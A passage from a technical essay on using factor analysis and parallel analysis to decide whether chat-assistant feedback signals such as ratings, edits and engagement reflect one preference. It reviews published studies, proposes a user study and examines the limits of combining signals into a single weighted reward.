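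If 500 answers have exactly the correlations in the harder example, a one-factor model fits badly, with an RMSEA of about 0.20 and a CFI of 0.84, even though the component version of parallel analysis kept one component. A two-factor model fits perfectly. For the safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an RMSEA of 0.32 with one factor. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three.

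The developer should test the model on answers that were not used to choose the groups. Otherwise the groups may reflect chance patterns in one sample, and the fit will look better than it is. A simple solution is to find the groups with half the answers and test them on the other half.

Even when two factors fit better than one, the signals may have a lot in common. A bifactor model measures this by giving each signal two loadings, one on a general factor that affects all the signals and one on a factor specific to its group. The factors are uncorrelated. If the general factor affects all six signals equally and the groups correlate at 0.4, the general factor accounts for 40 percent of each signal's variance and the group factor for another 20 percent. The table shows where the variance of an equally weighted sum of the six signals comes from.

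| Source of variance in the sum | Groups correlate at 0.2 | Groups correlate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 43% | 71% |
| The two group factors | 43% | 18% |
| Errors in single signals | 14% | 12% |

There are two factors, but when the groups correlate at 0.4, the sum still mostly reflects what all six signals share. At a correlation of 0.2, the group factors contribute as much as the general factor.

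With only two groups, this split depends on the assumption that the general factor affects all the signals equally. The same correlations also fit a model in which the general factor accounts for 60 percent of the variance in each evaluative signal and 27 percent in each engagement signal, and only engagement has a group factor. In that model, the general factor is whatever the evaluative signals measure. The developer can't tell from the correlations which model is right.

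### Velicer's test

In Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial test, the analyst removes the first component from all the signals, recalculates the correlations between them, and averages the squared correlations. The analyst repeats this after removing the first two components, the first three, and so on, then keeps the number of components that gives the lowest average. The average should fall while the components account for correlations among many signals, and rise once they mainly describe single signals.

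The six-signal example is difficult for this test:

| Components removed | Groups correlate at 0.2 | Groups correlate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.240 |
| One | 0.175 | 0.091 |
| Two | 0.100 | 0.100 |

When the groups correlate at 0.4, the average is lowest after removing one component, so the test misses the second factor. When they correlate at 0.2, the average is lower after removing two components than after one, but removing the first raises it. This is because removing a sum of all six signals leaves negative correlations between the groups, and with so few signals these outweigh the drop in correlations within the groups. The test has a further rule that the analyst should keep no components if removing the first raises the average, so applied strictly it gives zero components here, even though the data have two clear groups.

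### How often the tests are right

Researchers assess these tests by simulating data with a known number of factors and counting how often each test finds that number. Parallel analysis usually does well. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites a 1986 comparison of five methods in which parallel analysis was consistently accurate and about 65 percent of its errors were overestimates.

Small groups of correlated signals are an exception. One of Braeken and van Assen's hardest simulations had 500 cases and three factors correlated at 0.5. Each factor had three variables, with loadings of about 0.58. Parallel analysis found three factors in only 17 percent of the data sets. Revised parallel analysis found three in at least 99 percent, and a chi-square test of whether the model fits exactly did so in at least 94 percent.

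Braeken and van Assen's own method, the empirical Kaiser criterion, was right 97 percent of the time in the same simulation. It lowers the threshold for each eigenvalue according to how much variance the earlier ones have left, but never below 1. In the harder six-signal example, this minimum raises the threshold for the second eigenvalue from 0.64 to 1. The eigenvalue is also exactly 1, so whether the second factor is kept would depend on chance.

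Even Kaiser's rule did better than parallel analysis for short groups under the conditions where Braeken and van Assen expected their new criterion to work. Kaiser's rule was right 89 percent of the time on average, compared with 83 percent for parallel analysis and 97 percent for the new criterion. Kaiser's threshold of 1 is too low for unrelated variables, but the low threshold helps when the second eigenvalue is small.

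The same problem appeared in a questionnaire on guilt and shame with four subscales of four questions each. Earlier analyses had supported four factors, some of which correlated above 0.8. Parallel analysis found two factors in each of the two samples that Braeken and van Assen checked, while their criterion found four in one and three in the other. The correct number of factors is less certain here than in a simulation, because it comes from the earlier analyses.

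Most of these simulations assume that the factors explain the correlations exactly. Real signals also share many small influences, such as the time of day or the position of a button. Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, simulated 20 variables with three major factors and 200 minor ones. They also tested exploratory graph analysis, which treats variables as points in a network, links those that remain correlated after accounting for the rest, and counts the clusters. The table shows the estimated percentage of data sets in which each method found the three major factors when those factors correlated at 0.5. The major factors accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in strong variables and 20 to 40 percent in weak ones.

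| Variables and number of cases | Kaiser's rule | Parallel analysis | Revised version | Velicer's test | Graph analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 100 | 9 | 98 | 95 | 25 | 96 |
| Strong, 1,000 | 12 | 95 | 57 | 34 | 99 |
| Weak, 100 | 0 | 11 | 18 | 9 | 30 |
| Weak, 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 64 |

Parallel analysis works well here with strong variables, since each factor has six or seven of them. With weak variables, it finds about two factors too many because it also counts minor factors. The revised version does worse with more data for the same reason. It can detect a small second factor, but also many small influences that the developer doesn't care about.

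These results help explain why studies disagree about the revised version. It did very well in Braeken and van Assen's simulations, which had no minor factors. *Determining the Number of Factors Using Parallel Analysis and Its Recent Variants* (Lim and Jahng, 2019) compared 13 versions of parallel analysis and found that the original component version did best in most conditions, especially when the factor model was only approximately true. But its accuracy was unsatisfactory when loadings were weak and factor correlations were high. Lim and Jahng recommend treating the count as accurate to within one factor and comparing how much sense the neighbouring solutions make. For six signals, this would usually leave both one and two factors as possibilities, so the developer would also need the confirmatory models.

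### Very large logs

A company with a million answers can detect correlations far too small to matter. Suppose we add two signals, taps on a share button and taps on a copy button, to the example in which the groups correlate at 0.2. The new signals correlate at 0.02 with each other, because the buttons are side by side, and with nothing else. They produce a third eigenvalue of 1.02. This is within the range of chance for 500 answers, but with a million, the largest eigenvalue of random data should be only about 1.006, so parallel analysis keeps a third component for two signals that share 0.04 percent of their variance.

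*Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) describes an extreme case in a very large set of software measurements. Parallel analysis gave 21 factors and Kaiser's rule gave 5. The scree plot, in which analysts look for the point where the ordered eigenvalues level off, had bends at 2, 4 and 7. Theory suggested six factors, and the analysts tentatively kept seven.

Analysing a smaller random sample would reduce the number of factors found, but only because small factors become harder to detect, and the number would then depend on the sample size chosen. It is better to decide beforehand how much variance a factor must explain to be of interest. The developer can also check whether leaving a factor out noticeably changes the estimated correlations.

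A large log may also contain less information than its size suggests. If 500 answers come from only 25 people and the signals differ mainly from person to person, chance correlations will be closer in size to those in 25 independent cases than in 500. The limit for the largest random eigenvalue is then about 2.2 instead of 1.23. Ordinary shuffling treats every answer as independent, so it sets the threshold too low. Using one answer per person avoids the problem.

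### Thumbs, stars and skewed counts

Feedback signals are often yes-or-no reactions, which can appear to have two factors when there is only one. Suppose four reactions depend only on how much users value an answer. Users tap both a heart and a thumb for the best 5 percent of answers, and they copy the text and continue the conversation for the best 50 percent. The heart and thumb have a correlation of 1, and so do copying and continuing. But the correlation between either of the first two reactions and either of the last two is only 0.23, because most answers that users copy never get a heart.

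With 500 answers, parallel analysis keeps two components, because the eigenvalues are 2.46, 1.54, 0 and 0. The four-signal condition also fails, with products of 1 and 0.05. The apparent second factor reflects how common each reaction is.

Polychoric correlations are designed for this problem. The analyst assumes that each category corresponds to a range on a hidden, normally distributed scale. A user taps a thumb when their reaction passes some threshold on that scale, and for star ratings, the thresholds divide the scale into five ranges. The polychoric correlation estimates the correlation between the hidden scales. For two yes-or-no signals it is called the tetrachoric correlation, and in the example it would be 1 for every pair.

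These estimates are unreliable when a reaction is rare. At the rate in Google's coding logs, 500 answers would get about three thumbs, too few to estimate any correlation. The analyst also estimates the correlation between each pair of signals separately, so the full matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which an ordinary correlation matrix cannot have. Smoothing algorithms adjust the matrix to remove them. In *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms*, component analysis of polychoric correlations was nearly always right with two of these algorithms.

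Other simulations favour ordinary correlations. Cosemans and colleagues converted their variables to yes-or-no data in which 75 percent of each variable's values were the same. With strong variables, uncorrelated major factors and 1,000 cases, parallel analysis was right 93 percent of the time using ordinary correlations and 61 percent using tetrachoric ones. But they gave every variable the same split, so they did not test the problem of mixing rare and common reactions.

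Parallel analysis can also draw its random data from a normal distribution. *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* reports that polychoric correlations do better on skewed data if the random data keep the same category proportions, which column shuffling ensures. Tetrachoric correlations vary more by chance than ordinary ones, so thresholds from normal data are probably too low for them. A developer whose data include both rare and common reactions should therefore generate the random data by shuffling and compare the results from tetrachoric and ordinary correlations.

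Session lengths and other counts are skewed differently, and a few very long sessions can dominate a correlation. Taking logarithms reduces their influence. In *The Complexity of Social Media Response*, Kowalczyk and Hansen (2019) did this with counts of Twitter reactions before running parallel analysis.

### What a count leaves open

A test can find one dimension even when some signals point in opposite directions. If the evaluative and engagement signals in the example had a correlation of −0.4 instead of 0.4, the eigenvalues would still be 3.4, 1.0 and four of 0.4. The component version would again keep one component, but the engagement signals would need negative weights.

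The factor could also be a confounder. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), parallel analysis of AI benchmark scores gave five factors. Removing the effect of model size reduced the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, and a sixth factor then just passed the threshold. Some of what looked like general ability was therefore related to size. In a feedback log, removing the effect of users' general habit of reacting could similarly change the number of factors.

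A count of factors also treats large and small ones alike. In *Development and preliminary psychometric evaluation of a modified Chinese instrument*, a study of a questionnaire about exercise and diabetes, the common-factor version kept three factors in the first of several analyses. Their eigenvalues were 10.78, 0.59 and 0.41, compared with thresholds of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.29. The first eigenvalue was 18 times as large as the second.

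Researchers may reasonably keep fewer factors than the test indicates. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) kept two, although Kaiser's rule gave eight and parallel analysis six, because the eigenvalues dropped from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third. This was a judgement about which differences matter, and another team might have kept a different number.

The developer must also choose the weights on other grounds. Some people take the weights from the first component, but these depend on which signals the company logs. In the example with a correlation of 0.2 between groups, the first component gives all six signals the same weight. Suppose the company adds three more engagement measures, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the other engagement measures and 0.2 with the evaluative signals. Parallel analysis still keeps two components, but the first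 component now gives each engagement measure a weight of 0.38 and each evaluative signal 0.21, although what users want hasn't changed.

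## What real feedback data show, and how to test a chat assistant

In 2019, Kowalczyk and Hansen ran parallel analysis on public counts of retweets, replies and favourites from Twitter (now X). They found a single dimension, which they call engagement. Their paper is a useful example of applying the method to real reactions, but the result is easy to overinterpret.

### Three counts on Twitter

The two main samples contained 9.7 million tweets in 18 languages from 2017 and 29.9 million tweets from 2018. Only the first component passed the test in the 2017 sample, and Kowalczyk and Hansen report very similar results for 2018. The first component accounted for 72 percent of the variance in the 2017 sample and 77 percent in the 2018 sample. In a smaller sample of 2.8 million English tweets with images from 2016, it accounted for 83 percent.

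With three signals and millions of tweets, the test could only find one or two components. Shuffled columns in a sample this large are almost uncorrelated, so the three thresholds are in effect the variances of the three signals. If the signals correlate at all, the first eigenvalue is above the largest variance and the last is below the smallest. The test therefore keeps the first component and drops the third, and its result depends only on the second.

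It also had little chance of passing. Kowalczyk and Hansen took logarithms of the counts but did not put them on a common scale, so the count that varied most had the most influence. We can estimate how much each count varied in 2017 from the accuracy of their models for predicting it.

| Signal | Share of total variance | Weight in the component | Share of the signal's variance in the component |
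|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites | 60% | 0.880 | 93% |
| Retweets | 24% | 0.451 | 60% |
| Replies | 16% | 0.145 | 10% |

A second component had to explain more than 24 percent of the total variance to pass, and the first left only 28 percent for the other two combined. The first component is mostly a measure of favourites. A developer who replaced the three counts with it would lose about 90 percent of the variance in replies.

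Exposure is a more serious problem, because a tweet that nobody sees gets no reactions. In the 2017 sample, 59 percent of tweets had none. Suppose people see only half of all tweets, and each tweet they see has independent 50 percent chances of getting a retweet, a reply and a favourite. The reactions are then correlated only because each requires someone to see the tweet. About 56 percent of tweets get no reaction, close to the real figure, and each pair of reactions has a correlation of 0.33. The eigenvalues are 1.67, 0.67 and 0.67, so parallel analysis keeps one component, which measures exposure.

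Kowalczyk and Hansen also argue for their score on the grounds that it is easier to predict than any single count. Using information available when a tweet was posted, their model explained 50.7 percent of the variance in the score, compared with 49.3 percent for favourites and 30.2 percent for replies. But this information included the author's number of followers, which affects how many people see the tweet. We would expect the same result if the score mainly measured exposure.

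The counts also combine the reactions of many people, so the people who retweet a post may not be the ones who like it. A tweet that read "HELP ME PLEASE. A MAN NEEDS HIS NUGGS" had 3.5 million retweets and 1 million favourites. Another, about how no one is born hating people for the colour of their skin, had 1.6 million retweets and 4.4 million favourites. In a chat, one user produces all the signals on an answer, but the Twitter data can't show how one person's reactions are related.

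### Replies and votes on Reddit

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, used reactions on the discussion site Reddit to train models that recognise engaging comments. They recorded the number of direct replies to each comment, the depth of the longest conversation that followed it, and its upvotes minus its downvotes. Replies and depth had a rank correlation of 0.859. Votes correlated at only 0.349 with replies and 0.326 with depth.

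These correlations give eigenvalues of 2.07, 0.79 and 0.14, so parallel analysis of a large sample would keep one component too. That component explains 87 percent of the variance in replies and 86 percent in depth, but only 34 percent in votes. The factor in the one-factor model, which captures only what the signals share, explains just 13 percent of the variance in votes.

Replies and depth also partly measure the same thing. A comment's depth is 0 if it has no replies and at least 1 otherwise. Two signals with overlapping definitions can easily dominate the first component, and a chat service that logs both session length and number of turns would have the same problem.

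A dull comment in a popular forum can get more reactions than a good one in a quiet forum, and early comments get more than late ones. To reduce this confounding, Gao and colleagues trained their models on pairs of comments that replied to the same conversation and appeared within an hour of each other. This removes much of the difference in exposure, though social influence and visibility can still affect how many reactions a comment gets.

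Votes and replies stayed distinct in these matched pairs. Models trained on replies and on conversation depth each predicted the other measure reasonably well, but a model trained on votes predicted both poorly. Judging by the content of the comments, this may be because people can upvote a useful comment without having anything to add. Questions tended to start longer conversations. In one example, the models scored possible replies to "I love NLP!", where NLP is the study of language by computer. A reply that invited a discussion of how NLP works got the highest predicted depth, and one that pointed to a textbook got the most predicted votes.

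Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe public posts from before chat assistants were widely used. Gao and colleagues trained on comments from 2011 and 2012, but their way of choosing weights is still useful. They asked five judges about each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, and used the judges' preferences to decide how much predicted votes, replies and depth should count, which they could not have worked out from the correlations alone.

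### Several qualities in one signal

Even a single signal can mix several qualities. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), annotators scored 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with 21,000 answers, mostly from stronger models, and at least three annotators per answer. The table shows how each of the other attributes correlated with helpfulness.

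| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In the first dataset, the four attributes together explained 73.0 percent of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7 percent, so the helpfulness score largely repeated the correctness score. In a separate dataset, Open Assistant, overall quality ratings correlated at 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour. A developer who trains on helpfulness or quality alone gets little information about complexity, length or humour, which some users may care about.

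The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness is suspiciously high. In HelpSteer2, agreement between two annotators was about 0.79 on each attribute, so an average over three annotators would have a reliability of about 0.92. If annotators' mistakes on the two attributes were independent, the correlation could hardly exceed 0.92. They probably made some of the same mistakes on both, for example by scoring a pleasant answer too high on each.

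Correlations between signals depend on the answers people judge as well as on what people want, so they can differ between datasets. Nearly all the answers in HelpSteer2 were coherent, with an average coherence rating of 3.64 out of 4, so coherence no longer did much to separate helpful answers from unhelpful ones. Since training changes the answers, it can also change the number of factors.

Answer length can confound ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model to predict 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets and found that most of its predictions correlated highly with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero. Without this step, a factor analysis of the 19 scores could easily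 have found a large general factor that was partly length. However, the adjustment also removes any real benefit of a more detailed answer from the scores.

Comparisons don't come with separate scores for each quality, but researchers can look for the qualities in the text. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, started from 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and others by a GPT model. A language model turned each answer into a list of a few thousand numbers, written $\phi(x, y)$, and the researchers subtracted the list for the rejected answer from the list for the chosen one:

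$$z = \phi(x, y_c) - \phi(x, y_r).$$

They then found the principal components of these differences and used each one as a separate reward. The first component was about as accurate overall as an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, and others were more accurate on particular qualities. On pairs that tested humour, one component of a small model was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the ordinary reward model. On user-friendliness, the same component was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent.

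The researchers chose the best of 100 components for each quality using the same examples they tested it on, which inflates the scores. With 80 examples, the best of 100 random guessers would get about 64 percent right. The result for humour is far above that, but some smaller differences could be due to chance.

A fairer test fitted the weights to five examples of each quality and measured accuracy on the rest. For the small model, average accuracy rose from 71 to 90 percent, but 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 85 percent. For a larger model, the ordinary reward model scored 84 percent, the better set of random directions 88 percent and the principal components 93 percent. Much of the gain therefore came from giving each quality its own weights, which is evidence that no single set of weights suits all of them.

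Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a pair changes the sign of $z$ but not the product $zz^\top$, from which the components are calculated. Apart from a correction for the average difference, the components therefore depend on how the answers differ, not on which ones people preferred. Accuracy stopped improving at around 100 components, but this doesn't mean that people have 100 separate preferences.

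A single kind of feedback can also have several dimensions because people differ. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) described each user's reward as a sum of shared base rewards with user-specific weights. On the PRISM dataset, using more than about six base rewards brought little improvement, and the eigenvalues levelled off at about the same point. The original data had no overlap in what users judged, so the researchers added synthetic judgements from language models. The number six may therefore reflect how those models imitate people. The researchers point out that most datasets lack judgements of the same pair by several users, which makes it impossible to separate differences between people from differences between answers.

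### Ratings of assistants

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) comes closer to testing reactions to a chat assistant. In a pilot study, 514 Americans each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or following up on a job application. They used a different model for each task, in random order, and rated each conversation on 30 scales. One scale covered repeat usage, but the study had no thumbs, edits or logged engagement.

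Four eigenvalues were above 1, so Kaiser's rule gave four factors. The researchers did not use parallel analysis, but they did try other numbers of factors. Solutions with three and five factors gave impossible results, in which a rating shared more than 100 percent of its variance with the factors. They also tested five factors that they had expected. Two of these, task effectiveness and reasoning, had an estimated correlation of 1.006, so the researchers could not separate them using the ratings. The trust and safety factor was somewhat more distinct.

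Ratings within each final group were also closely correlated. The eight ratings for task performance and reasoning had a reliability of 0.969, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between ratings. This could mean that models good at one of the eight things are good at the others, or that participants formed one impression of a conversation and scored everything to match. Generous participants would also raise the correlations by scoring all six of their conversations highly.

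Strongly related ratings can still lead to different decisions. In the main study, 23,404 participants compared models in pairs. Grok 3 came second out of 28 models on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style. Participants called a tie in 65 percent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10 percent on the overall winner. Most ordinary conversations presumably didn't test the model's safety, so a trust rating based on them would contain little information.

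Psychologists use the term halo for an overall impression that affects every specific score. Halo is hard to detect from correlations between scores alone, because good essays, like good answers, often do well on several criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, measured the correlations that remained after a statistical model accounted for other differences in the scores. Under matched conditions, the median for the language models was 0.19 on one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, the median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for two human raters. An earlier comparison in the audit, using less closely matched data, had suggested that the language models showed more halo than people.

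*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) also found a difference between human and machine raters. Several measures of quality correlated positively in 200 pieces of feedback on students' work that people had labelled, but most pairs of measures had correlations near zero in 2,000 pieces that a language model had labelled. A developer who replaces human ratings with a model's may therefore get a different number of factors from the same criteria.

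The number of criteria limits what these analyses can find. The factor analysis in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) covers 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on five criteria and gives three factors: quality, accuracy and brevity. Correctness, completeness and style had loadings of about 0.8 on the first. But five criteria have only 10 correlations, and a three-factor model has 12 free loadings to fit them, so the data can't confirm that there are three factors. Similarly, data on three signals can't test whether a single factor lies behind them.

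Ratings, thumbs and votes may also agree partly because they all respond to the form of an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how well a program that reads only the surface form of answers could reproduce the labels in five public datasets. It matched between 55 and 67 percent of them, including 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of comparisons between chat models. The voters may still have judged substance, since better answers may also look better.

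A brief search in October 2026 found no published factor analysis of ratings, thumbs, edits and engagement measures on the same assistant's answers. Companies may have run one on their own logs without publishing it. The nearest results concern other questions. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) ran parallel analysis on conversations in which people asked assistants for advice, and kept six factors, but these describe how people phrase their requests. YouTube has a three-factor model of viewers' behaviour, but its developers chose the number of factors.

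### Why logs are not enough

A company could try to run the test on the feedback it already has, but volunteered signals rarely occur together. Suppose users give a heart to 0.1 percent of answers and a thumbs-up to 1 percent. If the two are unrelated, a million answers will contain about

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 10$$

with both. A third signal that occurs on 1 percent of answers would coincide with the other two about once in ten million answers.

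A real relationship would also be hard to see. If 50 answers had both reactions instead of 10, the correlation would still be only about 0.013. Even if every answer with a heart also had a thumbs-up, the correlation would be only 0.31.

An excess of answers with both a heart and a thumb wouldn't be good evidence of a shared preference anyway. Suppose a tenth of users give all the hearts and thumbs. On their 100,000 answers, the rates are 1 percent and 10 percent, so about 100 answers get both even if these users react at random, ten times as many as the simple calculation predicts.

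Restricting the analysis to answers that have every signal makes things worse, because it leaves a small group of enthusiastic users and excludes nearly everyone who read the answer, was satisfied and closed the window. The developer has to ask users for the missing signals.

### A study that could settle it

Suppose a company recruits 1,000 users who already use its assistant to write emails, letters or code. Each day for 20 days, it picks one of each user's conversations at random and asks for feedback on one answer, which gives 20,000 answers. The tasks have to produce text the user intends to use, because otherwise the edits would mean little. Petrova and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for conversations that took about 15 minutes each, including the ratings. At that rate, 20,000 conversations would cost about £45,000.

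Each kind of signal should have at least three measures, because parallel analysis often misses factors with fewer. For judgements, users could rate the answer, tap a thumb and compare the answer with a second one shown afterwards. For edits, the company could record the share of the draft users keep, whether they use the result and whether they ask for a rewrite. For engagement, it could log further turns, time in the conversation and whether users return the next day. Where two measures overlap by definition, as turns and time partly do, the analysis should allow their errors to correlate.

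Asking for feedback can change the behaviour it is meant to explain. A user who has just given a low rating might leave sooner, or stay to explain why. The company should ask immediately in a random half of the sampled conversations and after the session in the rest. It should then compare engagement in both groups with conversations where it asks nothing. It should also keep recording the thumbs users give without being asked, to check whether they follow the same pattern as the ones it asked for.

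The next step is to separate differences between users from differences between answers. The table shows a made-up example with two users and three conversations each.

| User | Ratings | Turns in the same conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 4, 3 | 10, 12, 14 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 6 |

Ana and Ben each gave their longest conversation the lowest rating, and for each of them the correlation between rating and number of turns is −1. Across all six conversations, the correlation is 0.48, which makes long conversations look like a good sign. It is positive only because Ana likes the assistant more than Ben does and also uses it more.

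The analyst finds within-user correlations by subtracting each user's average from that user's signals and correlating what remains. This removes stable habits, such as scoring generously or tending to talk for longer. Correlating the averages themselves gives the between-user correlations. Within-user correlations matter more for training, because the reward has to distinguish better answers from worse ones to the same request. Between-user correlations are more relevant to questions about the whole product, such as who keeps using it.

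The analyst should then run parallel analysis separately at each level. Within users, the analyst should shuffle each signal only among the same user's answers, which breaks the link between signals but preserves each user's habits. With nine signals and half of the users, the largest eigenvalue from chance should be at most about 1.06 within users and 1.29 between them.

Subtracting averages doesn't remove every outside influence on the signals. A tired user may give low ratings and leave early on the same day, and hard requests may lead to both bad answers and long sessions. To reduce this problem, the company could randomly assign each sampled conversation to one of two versions of the assistant, one of them known to be better. Tired users and hard requests would then be about equally common with both, so any difference in the average signals would come from the assistant. If the signals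 reflect one preference, the better version should move them in proportion to their loadings. The company should also record whether the user scrolled to the end of the answer, since someone who never saw the second half can't react to it.

The analyst should choose the number of factors using 500 of the users and test the model on the other 500. Splitting by user keeps the same person's habits from appearing in both halves. The company should write down in advance which models it will compare and what fit it will accept. Reasonable candidates are a single factor; separate factors for judgements, edits and engagement; and a general factor with smaller factors for each group.

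Even an excellent fit wouldn't show what the factor is, so the study needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the signals. Experts who see neither the ratings nor the logs could check facts, and tests could show whether code runs. Users could also judge the answer again a week later, once they know whether the refund arrived or the repair worked. If these measures conflict, the company has to decide which one the reward should follow.

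With such a measure, the company can estimate how much information is lost by merging the signals. It would predict the outside measure for the second group of users, first from the planned weighted sum alone and then from all the signals separately. If the separate signals predict it much better, the sum discards information that matters. The company should repeat the comparison for each kind of task, because session length might need a negative weight for coding and a positive one for language practice.

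A good result would apply only to the answers in the study. The correlations can shift when a different model writes the answers, as the change from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2 suggests, so the company would have to collect a new sample after each major round of training.

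## What one number can and cannot represent

Suppose such a study finds separate factors for judgements, edits and engagement. A developer could still merge the signals into one reward, just as a shopper can trade a laptop's price against its weight. What matters is whether the merged number puts answers in the order the developer would choose after looking at all the signals. People who argue about this tend to mix up three claims:

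- A weighted sum of the signals ranks answers correctly.
- Some function of the signals does, though it may not be a sum.
- One fixed function of the signals does so in every context, from debugging to language practice.

### Two cases that defeat a weighted sum

Long conversations can be good when the user is pleased and bad when the user is angry. If we score a pleased user as 1 and an angry one as −1, we can represent this by multiplying the score by the number of turns.

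| | 2 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased user | 2 | 10 |
| Angry user | −2 | −10 |

No weighted sum of mood and turns gives this order. The weight on turns would have to be positive to rank the longer conversation higher for pleased users, and negative to rank the shorter one higher for angry users. Rescaling the turns, for example by taking logarithms, doesn't help, because a long conversation would still add the same amount to the sum in both rows.

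The developer can get around this by logging the product of the two signals as an extra signal and giving it a weight, but only after noticing that the two interact. A simpler option is to count one reward only if another reaches a threshold, which *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes for rewards in general. Further turns would then add to the reward only if the user is pleased, so the reward wouldn't encourage long angry conversations, though it wouldn't penalise them either.

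The other case involves balance. A user asks for a wedding speech, and the developer scores drafts on the user's rating and the share of the draft kept. One draft is a joy to read but wrong for the occasion, so it scores (1, 0). Another is dull but usable as it stands, and scores (0, 1). A third scores (0.45, 0.45), and the developer thinks it is the best of the three. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that aren't negative, and aren't both zero, its total is

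$$0.45\,(w_1 + w_2) < 0.5\,(w_1 + w_2) \le \max(w_1, w_2).$$

The right-hand side is the total of whichever extreme draft does better, so the balanced draft always loses. If it had scored (0.55, 0.55), it would have won with any weights between 0.45 and 0.55 that add up to 1. Two equal negative weights would put the original balanced draft ahead of the two extreme ones, but they would rank a draft that scored zero on both signals above all three. Taking the smaller of the two signals works, because it gives 0 for both extreme drafts and 0.45 for the balanced one. Multiplying the signals also puts the balanced draft first.

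Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, cite this as a well-known limitation of weighted sums. If all the weights are positive, however, the winner is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative is better on one signal and at least as good on the others. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls this a classical result. The converse is false, because the balanced draft is also Pareto-optimal but doesn't win under any choice of weights.

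### Averages and single answers

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the balanced draft isn't worth choosing, because an assistant that writes each kind of extreme draft half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced draft's (0.45, 0.45) on both signals. This is a good reply if the developer only cares about average ratings and average time saved over millions of routine emails.

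This argument is less convincing when each answer matters. Each person who asks for a wedding speech gets only one. Under the mixture, half of these people get a speech they can't use, and the rest get one they don't like.

Maximizing a weighted sum doesn't reliably produce the mixture either. One extreme draft has the highest reward unless the weights are equal, in which case all mixtures of the two extremes tie, including writing only one of them. The penalty for diverging from the reference model breaks the tie. If the reference model writes all three drafts equally often and both weights are 0.5, the best policy writes the two extremes equally often. It writes the balanced draft 23 percent of the time when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.3 percent when $\beta = 0.01$.

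The table compares two ways of rewarding balance between two signals. The first averages each signal over the drafts and takes the smaller average, and the second takes the smaller signal for each draft and averages those values.

| Policy | Average signals | Smaller of the averages | Average of the smaller signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first draft | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Half first, half second | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
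| Always the balanced draft | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A developer who wants every speech to be acceptable can use the smaller of the two signals as a scalar reward for each draft. But no reward for single drafts can represent the aim of keeping both averages high. If the first draft earns $a$ and the second earns $b$, an equal mixture of the two earns $(a+b)/2$ on average, which can't be higher than both $a$ and $b$.

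In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider goals that depend on the expected totals of several rewards. They prove that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a goal only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes maximising the worst total and maximising one total subject to a limit on another. They require the reward to rank every policy correctly because training rarely finds the best one. If only the best policy mattered, a single reward would be enough whenever that policy always acts the same way in the same situation.

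### When a single number exists

Training maximises an average, and nobody knows in advance which answer the assistant will write or how the user will react. The reward therefore has to rank gambles as well as definite outcomes. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a number whose average ranks gambles correctly exists if and only if the preferences meet four conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply these conditions to reinforcement learning:

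- Completeness: the developer can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: a developer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a developer who prefers A to B still does so when a coin toss might replace either one with the same third outcome.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

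The proof also shows how to find the number. The developer gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. An answer with a good rating, a few edits and an irritated follow-up then has a utility of 0.8 if the developer would be equally happy with a gamble that has an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst.

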